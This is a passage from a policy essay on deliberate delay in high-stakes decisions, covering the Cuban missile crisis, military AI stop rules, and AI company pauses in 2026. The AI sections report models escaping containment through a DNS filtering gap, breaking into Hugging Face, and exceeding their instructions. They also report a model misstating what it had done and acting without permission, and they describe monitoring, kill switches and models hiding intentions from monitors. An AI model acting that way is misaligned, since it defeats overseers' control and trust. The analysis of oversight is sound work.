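When waiting is harmful and acting is dangerous, a government can take a limited step that it can later undo or extend. The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers met to discuss photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The meeting ended with the Pentagon studying a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Kennedy meanwhile kept to his announced schedule, including a lunch for the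 crown prince of Libya. Secrecy probably gave Kennedy more time, since neither the public nor the Soviet Union knew he had a decision to make.

Over the next five or six days, about 15 advisers often changed their minds, Kennedy recalled that December in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962). They settled on a quarantine, in which the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Kennedy called this a minimum starting point. If the quarantine failed, the United States could still take stronger action, but it couldn't have taken back an air strike. Kennedy said that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours, they probably would not have "chosen as prudently as we finally did."

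The early interest in an air strike supports Kennedy's account, although leaders tend to speak well of decisions that turned out well. Kennedy also said that several members of Congress suggested a different course when they first saw the evidence, on the day the crisis became public. He thought they would have agreed with his choice after five days of study. This roughly compares people who had hours with people who had days, though the members of Congress also had different jobs and information.

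The quarantine kept the option of an air strike open, but the delay made a strike more dangerous because Soviet crews kept working on the missiles. According to minutes of 20 October from the JFK Library, General Maxwell Taylor, the most senior military adviser, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles. Kennedy acknowledged that if the United States imposed a blockade and did not attack the sites, some fifty missiles could be ready to fire by mid-December.

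The quarantine gave leaders days to think, but it also created dangers. Savitsky, a Soviet submarine captain, called for the nuclear torpedo while American forces were tracking submarines near Cuba. He had only seconds to think, and nobody in Washington knew what was happening aboard. A limited step is safer if the accompanying orders also give junior officers more time, for example by keeping ships and aircraft farther from a submarine that has just surfaced.

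Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is judging it. To the United States, turning back a ship was reversible because the ship could sail again the next day, but the Soviet government might have seen it as a humiliation that required an answer. This matters less in network defence, because disconnecting one's own server rarely provokes anyone.

### Halting operations after a grave error

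Most of these devices apply before an action, but a stop rule applies after one has gone badly wrong and is meant to prevent a repeat. Brian Hudson proposes one in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, an AI targeting system would be suspended from similar missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approvals. The government would then have to explain publicly what part the system had played.

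Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its managers agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until engineers fix the cause. The law of war already requires armed forces to cancel an attack if they learn that the target isn't military, but that protects only the people at that target. The Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or safety.

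A halt helps more the sooner officials recognise the error. Hudson writes that the Maven system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If a fault in such a system caused one grave error in every 2,000 strikes, it would cause about seven in a campaign of that size. Stopping after the first and fixing the fault would prevent most of them. But if strikes continued at 1,000 a day and officials needed four days to work out what had happened, about two more would occur before the halt.

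Suspending the software may also leave the cause of an error in place. At Minab the targeting data were out of date, so planners who switched Maven off and used the same data would have made the same mistake. A halt must therefore cover the data and procedures as well as the program. A halt also leaves an army less able to fight, and an enemy could fake evidence to trigger one. Limiting it to missions like the one that went wrong reduces both problems. I think the harder problem is that officers have a reason not to admit an error if they know it will stop their operations, so the power to order a halt should lie outside their chain of command.

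### Three kinds of command safeguard

Commanders can be wrong, and automation may remove the people who would have told them so. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) points out that officers and soldiers can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A drone that replaces a human pilot does none of this. If ten people handle a terrible order and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one will object is 89%, compared with 20% if only one person handles it.

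Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. *Integrity of command* means forces act only on authentic orders, which they can verify with cryptographic codes. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids giving every unit the same weakness. *Soundness of command* checks the order itself. A second party may have to agree to it, or the people and systems that receive it may refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

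A computer can check a code in a fraction of a second, so confirming that an order is authentic adds almost no time. Containment takes work in advance but adds no delay when the order comes. It can even give leaders more time, because if an error affects only one squadron, they can investigate it before it affects the rest. Soundness is the safeguard that needs decision time, since someone has to consider whether the order is wise or lawful. A machine could apply a narrow legal test quickly, but it would judge the facts from the same data that misled the commander.

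Torges observes that commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which limits it. The third also usually requires their agreement. The American nuclear procedure fits this pattern, since crews authenticate a launch order but nobody has time to debate it. Of the devices in this section, two-person rules come closest to checking whether an order is sound, provided the second person may judge the order and not merely confirm who sent it.

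### Delay without a check

Any of these devices can add delay without improving the decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Levy and others in which people labelling medical records spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong, yet still did worse on them than on cases where it was right. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to find it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the country's trading halts failed to steady the market and only delayed prices from reflecting what investors knew.

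Governments delay decisions too. Kennedy complained of papers that "stay on desks too long," and said that a reply to a Soviet note in 1961 had taken many weeks to get through the State Department and the allied governments. Some of that time went into consultation, but Kennedy thought it was far too long. Agreement among advisers doesn't show that anyone has checked a decision, either. Kennedy said his advisers had been unanimous, and wrong, before the failed invasion of Cuba earlier that year.

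An organisation can test whether its delays help reviewers catch errors. If reviewers have to wait ten minutes before approving a recommendation and never change a decision in 500 cases, either the recommendations are excellent or the reviewers are not checking them. Planting recommendations with known errors in training exercises would show which, and would also help to set the length of the wait. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors in ten minutes and 124 in thirty, the extra twenty minutes would be better used to get a second source.

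## Speed and delay in AI companies' decisions

A company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable at the time, can wait more easily than a president under attack because it sets its own release dates and can move them. Its deadlines come mostly from competition, since a rival that releases a better model first may take its customers, investors and researchers. If the players in the two-player game described earlier are developers, the slower one loses business.

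AI companies decide whether to keep training a model, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it. Training looked like the harmless stage until 2026, when models that were still being tested got into other organisations' computers.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people who knew the process, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

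Both accounts could be true. If a proper test still took 26 weeks, a tester with one week would face a time pressure of (26 − 1) / 26, or 0.96. If automation had cut the work to two weeks, it would be 0.5. But automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a one-week test might well have missed them. The report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its checks under competition, but it doesn't show how many problems the shorter checks missed.

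### Rules that depend on competitors

A written safety policy could protect testing time if the company still follows it when a rival releases a model first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area. For "Critical" ability, it also requires safeguards during development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

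The clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with hacking and 90 of them can already get it from a rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards would stop only the other ten. The clause makes much less sense for accidents, because a model that breaks out of OpenAI's own test environment does damage regardless of what rivals have released.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival also allows a large drop in safety. If two careful developers score 80 on some scale of safety and a third releases a model at 30, both could drop to 31 and keep the promise. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The clause may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

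In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them.

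OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because of what rivals might do. Dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic checks its models less carefully. In August the company published a 186-page report on its safeguards and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed them. But competitors can no longer count on Anthropic to pause, which gives them less reason to pause themselves.

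### The August pause

OpenAI nevertheless paused work twice in 2026. In July, it was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced when the models got past the controls that isolated them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

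OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Engineers used the time to isolate the code that models write, restrict its access to the internet and extend monitoring. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of ability.

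Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The pause allowed time for a check that many runs had lacked. It also shows that a company can keep a written commitment despite competition.

The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." A pause can stop safety research too, since it needs the same computers, so OpenAI moved that work to the more secure systems first.

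The pause came at a bad time commercially. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said new models would still arrive soon but the pause would affect later releases. The article also mentions online commenters who suspected a company could use safety to explain a training run that was going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the case, though the changes OpenAI described were specific and expensive.

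### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and escaped a restricted training environment. An automatic stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October.

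On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching American government websites, and that it was reviewing the problem. The public learned of the pause hours later, so early reports such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) presented the two together. OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to a different problem, the escape.

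OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards now in place. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for gaps. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

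In August, OpenAI described new controls that should have kept a single compromise from opening a route to the internet. About a month later, a model found a route. Either OpenAI had not finished installing the controls or nobody had looked for this gap, and in both cases the first pause ended before the problem was fixed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued in August that developers need "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a delay of fixed length, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

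OpenAI lost about eleven days of work on its most capable models because of the September pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the pause also hurt it competitively.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two respects in internal tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

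Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its two faults would have made it harder for users to supervise. A user with little time often relies on the model's own summary of its work, and can't catch a mistake that the summary hides.

Testers found the faults in GPT-6.1 before its release, and managers cancelled it. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models instead, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The cancellation seems to have delayed OpenAI's next flagship by about a month and cost the company some of the money it had spent on GPT-6.1. One cancelled release isn't enough to tell how often OpenAI's tests catch such faults, because faults that nobody finds don't lead to cancellations.

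### Reviews before wider use

OpenAI now manages risk in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use. Stages help because a company can learn from a small group of users before it adds more. It can also withdraw a model from its staff within hours, but after a public release it can't undo what millions of customers have already done with the model.

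In one case, OpenAI suspended staff access to a model that could work for long periods, because it had taken actions its users hadn't intended. Researchers built new monitoring and replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the ones it missed to be minor. Replaying old incidents is a good way to test whether a delay has achieved anything, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure.

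OpenAI also wants to require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

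The people who review a model also need the power to stop its release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. These leaders are also responsible for revenue. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 suggests that they don't always prioritize a release, but the reviewers still depend on the leaders' agreement.

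### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

Human reviewers may need days to work out whether a model tried to break out, because they have to study long records of its actions. If the model keeps running, it may do harm before they finish. Halting it quickly gives them as long as they need to investigate, like disconnecting a server before finding out who broke into it. A mistaken halt wastes some computing time, but staff can restart the job.

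OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them afresh for every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

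The halt itself is a small part of the total delay. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the process lasts 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt accounts for about 1% of it. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in the hour before the halt begins and seven more during it. Monitoring software can now pause some jobs directly, which avoids most of that hour when the software detects the danger.

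One strength of the 30-minute rule is that a missed deadline at OpenAI should lead to a pause, whereas in the luggage experiment it counted as "no threat." Time pressure would then cause unnecessary pauses instead of missed warnings, unless staff tired of the interruptions and began to dismiss alerts too easily.

None of this helps if the monitoring system doesn't detect the problem. Part of the system reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's earlier research found that this method doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

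### When AI does more of the research

Lehane writes that OpenAI's agents can already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and that the company wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Supervisors could then have less time to review each experiment, as happened with target-finding software, because the agents would produce more experiments without adding reviewers.

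Automation also increases the temptation to cut tests, just as faster equipment increased the gain from hurrying the air defence officer. If agents shorten a model's development from six months to two, a two-month test goes from a quarter of the cycle to half.

Agents can speed up the checks as well. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. This should work well when people can easily confirm the result. For example, an agent that reports a gap in a network filter can prove it by getting through. It is harder to confirm an agent's verdict that another model is honest, particularly if the two were trained similarly and share the same faults.

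Automated research therefore leaves less time for review unless agents speed up reviews as much as research, or the company makes research wait for reviews. Lehane endorses waiting, writing that if OpenAI can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. To follow through, OpenAI would have to leave agents idle while human reviewers catch up.

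### The risk of handing over the lead

The main objection to all these delays is Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer pauses alone, it may lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, while a careless one goes on to build the most capable model.

How strong the objection is depends on how much a pause helps and who would take the lead. Let *a* be the risk of a catastrophe if the careful developer leads without pausing, *b* the lower risk if it pauses and still leads, and *r* the risk if a less careful rival leads. If *s* is the chance that the pause gives the rival the lead, pausing reduces the overall risk when

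*s* < (*a* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*).

Suppose *a* is 4%, *b* is 2% and *r* is 10%. The pause is then worthwhile if it has less than a 25% chance of giving a rival the lead. If the pause reduced the risk only to 3.5%, that limit would fall to about 8%. With *b* back at 2% and a rival nearly as careful, with *r* at 5%, the limit would rise to 67%. These numbers are invented, and the formula counts only the leader's risk. A developer in second place can also lose control of a model, which makes leading matter less than the objection implies.

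OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would use up 28% of a three-month lead and all of a two-week lead. The company most likely to overtake a developer that pauses is its closest competitor, which may not be the most careless one. In August, OpenAI's closest rival was Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, so a short pause didn't obviously risk putting a reckless developer in the lead.

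A company that races ahead can also lose its lead by doing so. The Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to suspend some research immediately. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A developer that says it must stay ahead for safety's sake also has to give up some of its lead for safety at some point.

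These replies work for delays of a few weeks. They are much weaker for a problem that takes a year to solve, because few companies would keep a lead that long and investors might not wait. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. If verification is slow, a company probably could not finish it unless its rivals slowed down too.

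## How to slow down when rivals may not

States have the same difficulty as AI companies, but pausing alone may lose them a battle rather than customers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection to slowing AI development on 8 September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Annett's article for the Institute for National Strategic Studies contains a military version of the argument, in which the side that decides better and faster forces its opponent into predictable moves and leaves it no room to adapt.

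The hardest objection to premise 5 is that rivals may not slow down. Its strength depends on how much a state loses by being slow when its rival is fast, and how much it gains by being fast when its rival is slow. If both are small, a state can slow down alone. If the loss is large but the gain is small, it needs some confidence that its rival will slow down too. If the gain is large, it also needs a way to catch a rival that cheats.

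### Slowing down alone

In the two-player game described earlier, a human-paced state got 0 when only its rival automated. Suppose survivable forces raise that payoff to 1. If a state that automates alone gets 2, the table becomes:

| | Rival is human-paced | Rival is machine-paced |
|---|---|---|
| **State is human-paced** | 3 | 1 |
| **State is machine-paced** | 2 | 1 |

Staying human-paced is now never worse than automating. If the rival holds back, staying human-paced yields 3 and automating yields 2. If the rival automates, both yield 1. The state therefore no longer has to guess what its rival will do. Even if it sees only a 10% chance of restraint, it can expect 1.2 from staying human-paced and 1.1 from automating. With the original payoff of 0, staying human-paced would have had an expected payoff of only 0.3.

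Survivable forces on one side aren't enough if automating while the rival stays slow still yields that side 4, more than it would get by staying slow too. That gain depends partly on whether the rival's forces would survive an attack, so a state that sends more submarines to sea protects itself and gives its rival less reason to automate. Each state therefore benefits when the other's forces are hard to destroy, though most generals would be reluctant to make that case to a legislature.

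A country can also take some less demanding measures without its rivals' agreement. Jeong and Yeo's *Preventing Blind Trust* suggests that the United States and China each train commanders to recognise the limits of AI systems. A commander can also require a longer review for strikes on buildings than for strikes on vehicles, since the enemy gains little from the delay.

The argument fails in close air defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds. If the ship needs 20 seconds to launch an interceptor and hit the missile, the crew has at most 30 seconds to decide. A two-minute check would lose the ship and its sailors, even if submarines elsewhere might save the country. The navy can still limit when the defences fire automatically, for example to wartime and to objects flying just above the sea, where airliners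 don't fly.

### What a law can require

A state can also bind its own officers by law. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A president with only seven seconds to decide would still satisfy that rule, because it covers who decides and not how long they have. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, wants Congress to prohibit fully autonomous nuclear weapons, but says a legal requirement for human oversight is not enough by itself. It lists compressed decision times among the remaining risks.

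In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

The group chose five seconds because research suggests that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars. The same figures may not apply to an operator, who may have to judge whether a stranger is a combatant, because most drivers are already familiar with traffic.

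The paper also seems inconsistent. It describes the choice between manual and automatic modes as meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, because the operator can't take in a recommendation and override it, yet its proposed minimum is five seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, an operator with five seconds faces a time pressure of (60 − 5) / 60, or 0.92. The reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent twenty seconds on each target, four times the proposed minimum. Commanders might also come to treat the minimum as the norm, which would make the law harmful where people now take longer.

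The proposal works better as a rule that makes commanders justify letting a machine fire without approval. They would need an exemption or a waiver, and Congress would learn about the waivers. The group accepts that time is only one requirement. Its account of the second Patriot accident in 2003 shows that extra time doesn't help an officer who doesn't realise that an order will let the system fire. After the deaths in the Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to act deliberately before they could fire. An officer then ordered launchers to ready status, apparently without knowing or remembering that the system would fire automatically once they were ready.

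The group also wants companies to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon buys it. This documentation could do more for oversight than the five seconds, because an officer who knows where a system tends to fail needs less time to check it. Requiring it would slow purchases slightly, but not responses in battle.

### What promises add

If the sides lack survivable forces but the payoff for automating alone is still only 2, each will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too, as in the earlier game. Neither gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so even an unverified promise can help. If it raises each side's confidence from 45% to 55%, both will hold back.

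In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser when the agreement was made, calls it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls the agreement a clear red line. But it isn't binding, and the governments would have to define autonomy before signing anything more formal, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg*.

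The sentence the presidents agreed on does not mention time, so a leader could comply with it while choosing from a list of software-generated options two minutes before a deadline. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that such a list may leave out more creative responses.

Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." This covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement. But Bessent's public description doesn't explain which actions are major or mention a minimum time for human review,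 so an officer who approved a hundred targets with one click would still be taking part in the decision.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes more specific proposals that two scholars made that September. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only people be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

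Sisson's rule could ease time pressure on leaders, even though it sets no time limit, if it leads to fewer intrusions into nuclear command networks. A government that detects such an intrusion may have only minutes to decide whether its rival is about to attack, and may fear losing the ability to respond.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. According to Jeong and Yeo, unofficial talks had not produced an agreed glossary, and the American side's terminology didn't include the phrase. The two governments could agree, for example, that control is meaningful only if a person has time to consult a source that doesn't depend on the machine. That requirement would be more useful than a fixed number of seconds, because the time needed varies so much between a ship's defences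 and a nuclear launch.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Decision time isn't among those four subjects, though negotiators could include it under oversight. American support looks doubtful because Trump had rejected global regulation of AI less than two weeks earlier, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

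Any agreement also has to outlast the software it covers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology into training and doctrine. That has generally been true, but the Pentagon now wants to deploy new models within 30 days of release. An agreement about how long people have to decide would stay relevant longer than one about particular kinds of model.

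### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American planes were on their way to investigate. This gave Soviet officers who saw the planes take off an explanation other than an attack.

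The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Jiang had proposed a dedicated military hotline on which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

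A hotline helps only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. To shorten the delay, leaders could approve a few standard messages in advance. A duty officer could then report within minutes that an operation was under investigation, while leaders decided what to say next.

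The caller may also be lying. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI intrusions are deliberate, and that the responsible government calls to say it was an accident in 16 of those 20 cases and in 76 of the 80 real accidents. A call then lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate only slightly, from 20% to 17% (16 in 92). But suppose the caller also supplies a way to shut the program down, and that attackers do this in only 2 of their 20 cases, while governments responsible for real accidents do it in all 76 cases where they call. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate then falls to 2 in 78, or under 3%. A hotline is therefore most useful for passing on information that the other side can check.

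The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea left captains with fewer ambiguous movements to interpret in seconds. The two countries' warships had been passing dangerously close and aiming weapons at each other. Their navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby, and to give notice, normally three to five days, of actions that could endanger shipping. They also met every year to discuss violations.

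The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or require inspections. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and a crew could see for itself when the other side broke the rules. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the new American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures of this kind, which are voluntary and have no means of enforcement. However, neither government can see the other's software the way a captain can see a gun turning.

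Advance notice also has to reach the people on duty. In January 1995, Norway told Russia that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the message didn't get to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers established that the rocket posed no threat.

### Checking a promise about software

Software is harder to verify than silos, which inspectors can count, or bomber bases, which satellites can photograph. A state can replace software overnight without any outward sign, and the same program may have a manual mode to show inspectors and an automatic mode for war. Inspectors who examined it closely enough to be sure of what it does would also learn how to attack it. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Greitens asked the former Pentagon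 official Michael Horowitz how meaningful promises of human control were when the use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify."

Even a perfect inspection of the software would leave out the person. It could establish that the system waits for approval, but not that anyone uses the time to check. States would therefore have to rely on indirect signs:

| What a rival could examine | What it would suggest | What it could miss |
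|---|---|---|
| Force posture, such as missiles that take hours to ready | Leaders have time to wait | Who or what decides after that |
| Exercises in which leaders question or reject warnings | Staff practise checking | Exercises staged for observers |
| Logs of when a person received and approved each proposal | How long reviews take | A second system that keeps no logs |
| Notice of missile tests and large exercises | Fewer launches that look like attacks | Automation of the response |

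Of these options, force posture best suits a promise about time. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, it can't launch them within seven minutes, whatever its software does. Inspectors would check how quickly the country could launch, without having to examine its algorithm. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, provided for inspections and regular notifications, but Perry World House notes that it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

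Missile launch notifications are easier to revive because neither side has to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The John Quincy Adams Society suggests joint missile notification alongside its other proposals for the United States and China.

Logs could reveal the most about both oversight and military operations, so sharing them carries a risk. A state could instead share a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. After an accident, it could release the relevant entries, and its rival could confirm they were original. The fingerprint would expose later changes, but not entries that were false when first recorded.

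None of these signs has to be very reliable if cheating brings only a modest gain. Suppose a state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from cheating undetected, and 1 if its rival detects the cheating and automates too. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating yields an average of 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is less than 3 when *d* is above one third. Four independent signs that each had a 20% chance of exposing a cheat would have a 59% chance between them. But if undetected cheating could win a war and was worth 10, *d* would have to be above about 78%. The calculation also assumes that the rival detects the cheating in time to respond.

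For now, governments are mostly discussing smaller steps. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices instead of negotiating anything like an arms-control treaty. They want delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Exchanging practices seems a sensible way to begin, since the two sides can't verify limits they haven't defined, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that expects its rival to cheat. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements will have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

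### Promises that bind only the honest

A sceptic could still object that promises restrain only governments that mean to keep them. Legislators, journalists and officials who leak documents may expose a democracy that breaks its word, while a more secretive rival automates unnoticed. A state that kept its promise would then be slower than its rival and wrongly confident that the rival was slow too. Brown and colleagues at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, who propose battlefield circuit breakers, partly concede this point. They accept that a pause may cause short-term defeats for defenders, but think that keeping a skirmish from becoming a war justifies the risk.

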